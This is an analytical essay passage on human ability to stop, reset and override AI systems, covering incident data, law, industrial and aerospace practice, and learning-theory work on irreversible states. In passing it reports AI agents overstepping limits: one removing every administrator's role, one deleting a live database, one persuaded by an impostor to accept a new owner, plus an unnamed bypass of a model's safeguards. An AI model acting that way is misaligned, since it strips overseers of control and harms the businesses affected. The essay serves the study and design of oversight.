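In 340 of the 972 incidents where no one stopped the system, someone could have used an existing stop. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something was missing. The missing element was legal authority rather than technology in 506 of these, but it was technical in 51 of 64 cases of physical harm and in 30 of 35 cases involving agents.

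The 51 physical cases include 18 chatbots and similar systems, mostly linked to self-harm or bad medical advice. Of the 30 agents, 15 were vehicles, 8 were robots, only 6 were software agents, and one was another kind of system. The result is reasonable evidence that vehicles and robots have lacked ways to stop in time, but very weak evidence about software agents like the one moving the database.

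The coding is also uncertain. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80 percent of incidents, and on whether a stop had been feasible in 60 percent. Some agreement happens by chance, especially if most incidents fall into one category. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. For the first question, this implies that coders assigning labels at random, in the same proportions, would have agreed about 63 percent of the time.

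Two models can also make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed and changed the coding in five, though he had deliberately picked hard ones. He also settled the disagreements about agents and physical harm himself, so the smallest groups depend considerably on one scholar's judgement. There is no agreement rate for the division into legal and technical gaps, because he recorded that division only after resolving each case. The division depends heavily on his convention of classing harm from deepfakes and other AI-generated content as a legal gap. Perez acknowledges that a reader who gave more weight to the technical difficulty of screening such content would call many of those cases technical.

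Like the list of robotaxi incidents, the database tends to miss stops that quietly prevented harm, so people could have stopped the system in well over 20 percent of dangerous situations. The study also gives no figures for what state the system was in after a stop, so it cannot show how often stopping made things worse.

### What the law means by a safe state

The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to halt "in a safe state". Under Article 14, the system's provider must build in a stop button or similar procedure, and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign people to oversee it. A separate provision requires deployers to suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

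The Act doesn't define a safe state. The provider of the database agent could argue that killing the agent achieves one, because the agent can then do no more damage. A locked-out customer could argue that the state is safe only once the batch has been finished or rolled back. The Act also leaves open what evidence justifies pressing the stop button. Public authorities can order a company to withdraw or recall a system, but none has the power to press the button.

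Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain binding stop requirements: the AI Act, a California law on labelling AI-generated content, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws and one from Vietnam. Three of these require stopping the running system, and the others require stopping a service or somebody's use of it. The California law, for instance, requires a provider to revoke the licence of a customer who has disabled the labelling, but other customers' copies keep running. The survey leaves out laws on existing activities such as driving, so it omits Germany's rules on technical supervisors.

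None of the seven fully settles how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume, though there are partial answers. One of the Chinese measures requires providers to store the relevant records when they stop a service because of a major security threat. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require developers to preserve the model and its operating data. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, which is close to the question of whether the stopped state is safe for everyone else.

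### Who may restart it?

After an emergency stop on a factory machine, someone must reset the stop before anyone can start the machine again. ISO 13850 requires the reset to be a deliberate human action and does not allow the reset itself to start the machine. ISO 12100 allows the reset only at the place where the stop command was given. A supervisor in an office therefore can't cancel a stop that a worker ordered because of something not visible from the office.

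*Hierarchy of risk reduction measures*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, describes a mechanical way to let the person in danger prevent a restart. To open the gate in a machine's safety fence, a worker takes a key from the control panel and uses it in the gate's lock. The lock traps that key and releases a second one, which the worker can carry inside. Nobody can restart the machine without the first key, and the lock holds it until the second is returned.

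Firefighters who block a Cybercab's door open to keep it parked rely on the car's software to detect the open door. A trapped key, or an electronic equivalent that the car can check offline, would protect them better.

But the factory rules, applied strictly, would have prolonged the stoppage in Wuhan. If someone has to reset each of a hundred cars in person, the last one may block the road for hours after the network recovers. A rule that depends on why the car stopped would make more sense. If a person at the scene ordered the stop, someone at the scene should have to clear it. If the car stopped only because it lost its connection and its checks find no other fault, it could resume by itself when the connection returns. ISO's ban on automatically returning to normal operation after a minimal risk manoeuvre appears to rule this out. The ban is right when a sensor is damaged, but probably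 too strict when the car has only lost its connection.

Aviation has the most developed procedure for restarting a whole fleet. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, after two crashes, before anyone had established the cause and without setting a date for the aircraft's return. In November 2020 it lifted the order and specified the corrective work each aircraft needed before its next flight. The aircraft could return once the danger was removed, even if the accident investigation was incomplete.

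AI companies have so far had to work out such conditions as they go. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after someone demonstrated a way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on July 1, after training a filter that blocked the method. This looks much like the aviation sequence of halt, repair and conditional return, but no AI law specified in advance what Anthropic had to prove, or to whom.

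The company with the half-moved database could set its own conditions for a restart before the agent starts work. It might require that the two databases agree on every account and that somebody has fixed the fault that prompted the stop. A person who has checked both conditions would then give the agent new credentials, which the agent must not be able to issue to itself.

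## How should designers weigh an override against the harm it can do?

An override can free a stuck system, but someone can also use it at the wrong moment. If designers leave it out to prevent misuse, the system has to avoid states it cannot leave, or get help in time. It can't learn this by trial and error alone, because a single mistake may leave it permanently stuck.

### Why trial and error fails

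Most learning algorithms try things and keep what works. Their guarantees are about *regret*, the gap between the reward the learner collected and what a better policy (a rule for choosing an action in each situation) would have collected. If regret grows more slowly than time, the average regret per step shrinks towards zero, and the effect of early mistakes on that average fades.

That reasoning holds only if the learner can make up for its mistakes. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with a "Heaven or Hell" example. A learner has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it can't tell which is which. If Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and Hell gives 0, a learner that guesses wrong on the first of 1,000 steps has a regret of 999, whatever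 it learns afterwards.

Researchers usually avoid the problem by putting the learner back at the start after each attempt, or by assuming that it can get from any state to any other, which would leave nothing outside the first section's set A. Some instead define regret so that a learner in Hell counts as successful if it does as well as anything could from there. By that measure, a taxi stuck on a railway line would count as fully successful if it stayed there.

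### Asking a mentor

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a learner that sees the situation at each step and either acts or queries a mentor, who shows what she would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, by which they mean any irreparable harm. The learner's score is the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. A 99.99 percent chance at each step leaves only about a 37 percent chance over 10,000 steps. The learner never observes the probabilities, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

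Their first result is that, in general, a learner that asks its mentor for help less and less often can do arbitrarily badly, even if the mentor could avoid catastrophe with certainty. A learner therefore either needs constant supervision or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

Two assumptions change this. The mentor's policy must come from a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting without catastrophes. And what is safe in one situation must be almost as safe in a similar one, which they call local generalization. Write μ(s, a) for the chance that action a avoids catastrophe in situation s, and m(s) for the mentor's choice there. Then for some constant L and any two situations s and s′,

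|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′).

If L is 0.5 and the situations are 0.02 apart, using the mentor's answer from one in the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most one percentage point.

The algorithm is fairly simple:

1. An ordinary learning method proposes an action.
2. The agent searches its past queries for a nearby situation in which the mentor took that same action.
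3. If it finds one, it takes the action.
4. If it finds none, it asks the mentor, copies her action and stores the answer.

The agent also asks the mentor at random times to improve its proposals. As the run gets longer, the agent's total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor's goes to zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks. The 2025 paper extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. In an environment with irreversible changes, infinitely many states and no resets, both the agent's regret and its number of queries grow more slowly than time.

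This is an advance on assuming that every error is recoverable, but the bound on queries is weak. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the query rate falls roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)) over T steps. Ignoring constants, the bound falls to one query every ten steps after 10,000 steps when n is 1, a million when n is 2, and 10²² when n is 10. A camera image takes far more than ten numbers to describe. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, though starting the agent with a set of recorded examples could help a lot.

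The agent also has to measure similarity perfectly, which means always recognising an unfamiliar situation, and nobody knows how to build an agent that can. A dark level crossing may look much like a dark junction, and if the agent rates the two as similar, the agent will use the wrong answer without asking the mentor. The mentor's mistakes carry over too, because the agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as she would.

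For vehicle fleets, the most doubtful assumption is that the mentor answers every query before the agent has to act. Even if the long-run query rate is low, the queries can all arrive on one evening, as they did at Waymo's help desk.

### If nobody answers

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor. At each step, the agent either abstains or commits to an existing policy that works in familiar situations. Abstaining always earns 0, while committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount.

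They prove that an agent has to be cautious, because one that always commits on its first step can have infinite expected regret if situations vary wildly enough. They also prove that no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee that its average loss shrinks if every situation is far from anything familiar, because the agent cannot safely test whether committing is good and learns nothing by abstaining. For cases between these extremes, they give an algorithm that commits only within a trusted region around the familiar cases, and only where the evidence so far doesn't show that committing is harmful.

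For stuck states, as in the off-switch game, the weak point is the assumption that abstaining has a value of 0. The taxi at the dark junction is already abstaining, and is blocking the road by doing so. If waiting does more harm every minute, the agent has no harmless default, and somebody else has to be able to act.

### Keeping a way back

An older approach is to train a system to stay where it can recover by itself. In *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017), a simulated robot learns two policies together, one for doing its task and one for returning to the start. Before each action, the return policy estimates how likely the robot is to get back afterwards. If the estimate is too low, the program blocks the action and the robot returns to the start.

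In a small grid world, raising the threshold for blocking from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78 percent without slowing learning. In a harder puck-pushing task, the robot eventually matched the usual method's reward with half as many manual resets. It still needed some because the return policy is poor at detecting danger early in training.

Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained a robot to recognise when it was stuck and call a person. People have to label some states as recoverable or not. Once the robot is stuck, it stays stuck, so a binary search can find the moment it got stuck using only about ten labels for a run of 1,000 states. On object-handling tasks, the robot needed around 100 interventions in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than with earlier methods.

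Results with newer robot models are less favorable to learned recovery. In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two large pre-trained models on simulated tasks of putting objects onto receptacles. With the scene reset before every task, both models succeeded about 65 percent of the time. When the scene was reset only once every 32 tasks, one model's success rate fell to 0 and the other's to 2 percent, partly because objects drifted out of the arm's reach.

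Returning the arm to its usual starting pose between tasks raised the better model's success rate to 14 percent. Training the robot to put objects back, an approach Wu and colleagues credit to Eysenbach, did no better than periodic resets. Putting objects back was as hard to learn as the task, and the robot could get stuck while practising. A simple scripted check that reset the scene whenever an object was off the table or out of reach raised success to 64 percent. It was also the best method when every method had the same budget of 1,000 resets.

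These are tabletop simulations, and a car shouldn't reach its first stuck state during training. Still, the gain came from noticing the stuck state and bringing in outside help, which is what an override allows people to do. Designers could instead automate the help with skills the robot already has. In *ENPIRE* (2026), software agents restore a real robot's workspace by calling a series of ready-made handling routines. Presumably this also fails once the object is on the floor.

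### An illustrative comparison

A system will sometimes need people to intervene, and the designer has to decide whether letting them do so is worth the misuse. As an invented example, suppose that in a million trips, cars get into 100 troubled states. Without local controls, 5 of them stay unresolved until serious harm occurs. With local controls, only 1 does, but people also intervene wrongly 20 times, for instance by grabbing the wheel from a car that was driving correctly.

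Let U be the harm from an unresolved case and W the harm from a wrongful intervention. The total harm is 5U without the controls and U + 20W with them. Fitting the controls is therefore better if 4U is more than 20W, which means an unresolved case is more than 5 times as harmful as a wrongful intervention.

Now suppose that a shared outage, such as a blackout, hits the fleet during another million trips.

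| Per million trips | Ordinary | With a shared outage |
|---|---|---|
| Unresolved cases without local controls | 5 | 50 |
| Unresolved cases with them | 1 | 10 |
| Cases the controls resolve | 4 | 40 |
| Wrongful interventions | 20 | 20 |
| Controls are better if U/W is above | 5 | 0.5 |

The threshold is the number of wrongful interventions divided by the number of cases the controls resolve. The outage means the controls resolve ten times as many cases, but it doesn't change the number of wrongful interventions, so the controls are worth having even if an unresolved case is only slightly more than half as bad as a wrongful intervention.

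This barely changes the reliability figures. Without local controls, 99.9995 percent of ordinary trips avoid an unresolved case. In the outage period the figure is 99.995 percent, which still looks excellent. Averaged over a year of twelve equal periods, one with an outage, it is about 99.9991 percent.

Averaging over the year moves the threshold to about 2.9. If an unresolved case is twice as harmful as a wrongful intervention, leaving the controls out causes less harm over the year (210 units, against 282 with them) but much more during the outage (100 units, against 40). A designer could accept that if harms simply added up.

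Fifty cars stuck in one city on one evening each do more harm than they would alone, because they compete for the same tow trucks and block the same ambulances. U should therefore be larger in the outage column. A company that tests its cars only in ordinary months won't observe the outage case at all.

Nobody has published figures for a real fleet that would fill in this table. The takeover studies suggest that W is highest in a moving car, so a control that works only when the car is stopped could lower both W and the number of wrongful interventions.

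### Designs between a steering wheel and nothing

Most of the useful designs lie between having a control and having none, the only two options in the comparison. These designs cover different failures, so a designer should first identify the failure to be covered and then choose the device.

| Design | Failure it covers | What can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Controls locked to trained staff | Passenger misuse, and a lost link if the lock works offline | No key-holder nearby, or no power |
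| Emergency access account | Administrators losing their rights | An agent that can edit the account, or a failed sign-in system |
| Timer that restores access | Lost contact | Harm that comes before the timer runs out |
| Independent communication link | Failure of one network | A cause that takes out both |
| Manual stop for anyone present | A system that keeps doing harm | A state in which stopping doesn't help |
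| Minimum service without AI | A long outage | Staff who have lost practice |
| Delay before an action becomes final | A destructive mistake | Harm caused by the delay |
| Records out of the agent's reach | Deletion or alteration | Old or untested copies |

**Locks.** Suppose a lock prevents 18 of the 20 wrongful interventions, but getting a key to the car takes long enough that 2 ordinary cases stay unresolved instead of 1. The total harm is then 2U + 2W. Locked controls are better than no controls if U is more than two-thirds of W, whereas unlocked controls require U to be more than 5 times W. Unlocked controls are better than locked ones only if an unresolved case is more than 18 times as harmful as a wrongful intervention. That could well be true on a railway crossing, but probably not at most junctions. This all assumes that the lock works offline.

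**Emergency accounts.** The software equivalent is an administrator account that nobody uses in normal work, with its credentials sealed offline. With one, the company whose agent removed every administrator's role could have regained access, provided the agent couldn't change that account too. The account also has to bypass the normal sign-in system, or an outage like Amazon's would block it.

Engineers have used **timers** longest on spacecraft, which nobody can reach in person. A command-loss timer restarts whenever a command arrives from Earth. According to the encyclopedia entry *Command-loss timer*, if the timer runs out, the spacecraft responds as if its receiver has failed and tries to restore contact, sometimes by switching to backup hardware. Without the timer, a receiver fault could disable the spacecraft permanently.

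Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes how NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory designs automatic responses to faults. Most of them eventually switch themselves off, so that a false alarm can't keep them running forever. The command-loss response is the exception, and repeats until a command gets through. In safe mode, a spacecraft turns off equipment it doesn't need, moves to an attitude that keeps its temperature safe, switches to a low-gain antenna and sets up communication links in both directions. Its safe state therefore includes being reachable, which J3016 does not require of a stopped car.

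A taxi could use the same approach and start accepting an offline key from a responder after standing in a live lane without contact for three minutes. With the illustrative numbers, access that opens only during an outage is the best choice whenever U is between 0.5 and 5 times W, because it avoids the misuse in ordinary months and still resolves 40 cases in the bad one. The wait adds three minutes to T, the time people need to act, so on a railway crossing the timer should be much shorter or absent. The taxi should still check the responder's identity during an outage, or a thief could gain access to the controls by jamming the signal.

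Timers can also make stopping the default. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez discusses proposals for AI processors that stop unless someone regularly renews their authorisation. This is a strong safeguard when people can't reach a system to switch it off. In a robotaxi fleet, however, it could cause another stoppage like the one in Wuhan, because every car that missed a renewal would halt.

A backup is also weak if nobody has tested it. NASA's *MPL Uplink Loss Timer Software/Test Errors (1998)* (2001) records that engineers had not properly verified before launch that the Mars Polar Lander could switch to its redundant systems. The agency concluded that engineers should test the switch with assumed failures on either side and in every phase of the mission. Morgan adds that designers normally assume one fault at a time. That assumption did not hold for Voyager 2 in 1978, when one of its two receivers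 failed and so did a component in the other.

**Independent links.** The Aerospace Corporation, a US space research organisation, has a sample requirement that people can still reach a spacecraft after a fault in its main receiving path. Its suggestions include spare receivers, antennas that work in any direction, and slower transmission for emergencies. Telling a driverless taxi to "go" or "pull over" takes very little data, so a slow satellite link might be enough if the car can judge the manoeuvre itself.

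The second link helps little if it fails along with the first. Suppose each link is down one-thousandth of the time. If the failures are independent, both are down one-millionth of the time. But two mobile networks on the same city grid can fail together in a blackout. If shared causes like this also take out both links one ten-thousandth of the time, the total time both are down is about 100 times higher, and making either link more reliable hardly changes it.

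### Perez's backups for a stop that fails

Perez assumes that some stops will fail, however good the law is. He borrows from climate policy, which tries to reduce the danger and also prepares people to live with what remains. He proposes several backups that don't rely on AI.

If an agent controls physical equipment, the supplier should have to fit a clearly marked manual control that lets anyone present start a safe stop without a password or technical knowledge. This would suit a factory robot or a kitchen appliance. By Perez's own limit, it covers only hazards that someone on the spot can interrupt, so it would do nothing at the dark junction.

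Hospitals, banks and utilities should also have a duty to maintain a defined minimum of essential services while an AI system is down, such as triaging patients, authorising payments or keeping the water running. Each sector would set its own minimum. A regulator would need such a plan too, or it might depend on the system it has to order stopped. This is the best of his proposals for unrecoverable stuck states, because it doesn't require anyone to free the system. A city could apply the same idea to robotaxis by making sure ambulances have routes around a stalled fleet.

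His other two proposals limit what an agent can make permanent. Under the first, the law could require a delay before certain actions take full effect, so that a person can step in. For example, a bank would hold a transfer before settling it, or a deleted file would stay recoverable. Under the second, institutions would keep offline copies of essential records and practise restoring them, and individuals could keep copies of their medical and financial records in a vault that no agent can reach.

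A one-day delay on removing administrator roles would have saved the company in the first section. But if a thief is using one of those accounts, a day is far too long. Perez allows exceptions where delay is dangerous, and the exception here could be narrow. The agent could suspend any single account immediately, but removing the last working administrator would always have to wait for a person. A delay is easier to justify in the case of PocketOS, whose database was deleted in nine seconds, because hardly any company needs to destroy its live data and backups within the same minute.

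### Could someone hijack the override?

Any override meant for authorized people could also be used by someone else. A thief could copy a responder's key, an impostor could talk an agent into accepting a new owner, as happened to Ash, and a robber could stop a taxi to get at its passenger. One view is that these risks make it safest to have no override at all.

Attackers can still target cars without local controls, because the company sends the cars commands remotely. An intruder who took over that channel could reach the whole fleet, whereas a stolen steering-wheel key lets a thief move one car at a time. Designers have to secure the remote channel whether or not the cars keep local controls.

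Spacecraft engineers face the same conflict but keep the backup. NASA's *Space System Protection Standard* (2022) generally requires missions to encrypt their commands. If the primary link is encrypted, a backup link can have somewhat weaker protection, but it must at least use authentication, which proves who sent a command without necessarily hiding its content. NASA's stated reason is that missions must balance control over commands against "the ability to recover from an anomalous condition". The standard also describes hardware commands, which the spacecraft carries out on receipt without using its flight software. Like the small verified module that Carey wanted for shutdown, they can work when that software has failed. NASA suggests treating the details of these commands as sensitive.

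Perez wants the same separation for AI agents. A stop command needs proof of the sender's identity and authority, and the system that checks and enforces the command should run independently of the agent.

A manual control that needs no credentials carries different risks from a remote override. It requires physical presence, which is a crude kind of authentication but limits the damage. Someone standing at a machine can stop only that machine, and other people can usually see who did it. A forged remote command could stop a thousand machines from another country.

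Designers can limit the scope of a control in other ways. A responder's key might work on only one stationary car and let the responder move it at walking pace for ten minutes. An emergency account might be able to restore roles but not read customers' data. Strict identity checks often slow down the right person, but these limits reduce W without doing so. They can still hinder a rescue, since a car limited to walking pace may not clear the tracks before a train arrives.

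Separating the right to stop a car from the right to take it over helps for a similar reason. A passenger needs to be able to ask for a stop but not to steer, whereas the officer at the dark junction needs to steer. If each person has only the control they need, someone who steals a passenger's phone can't use it to drive the car. The right to stop still needs limits, because an intruder who could only stop cars might halt a whole fleet on a motorway. A company could let one employee stop any single car immediately but require two people to approve an order that stops a hundred.
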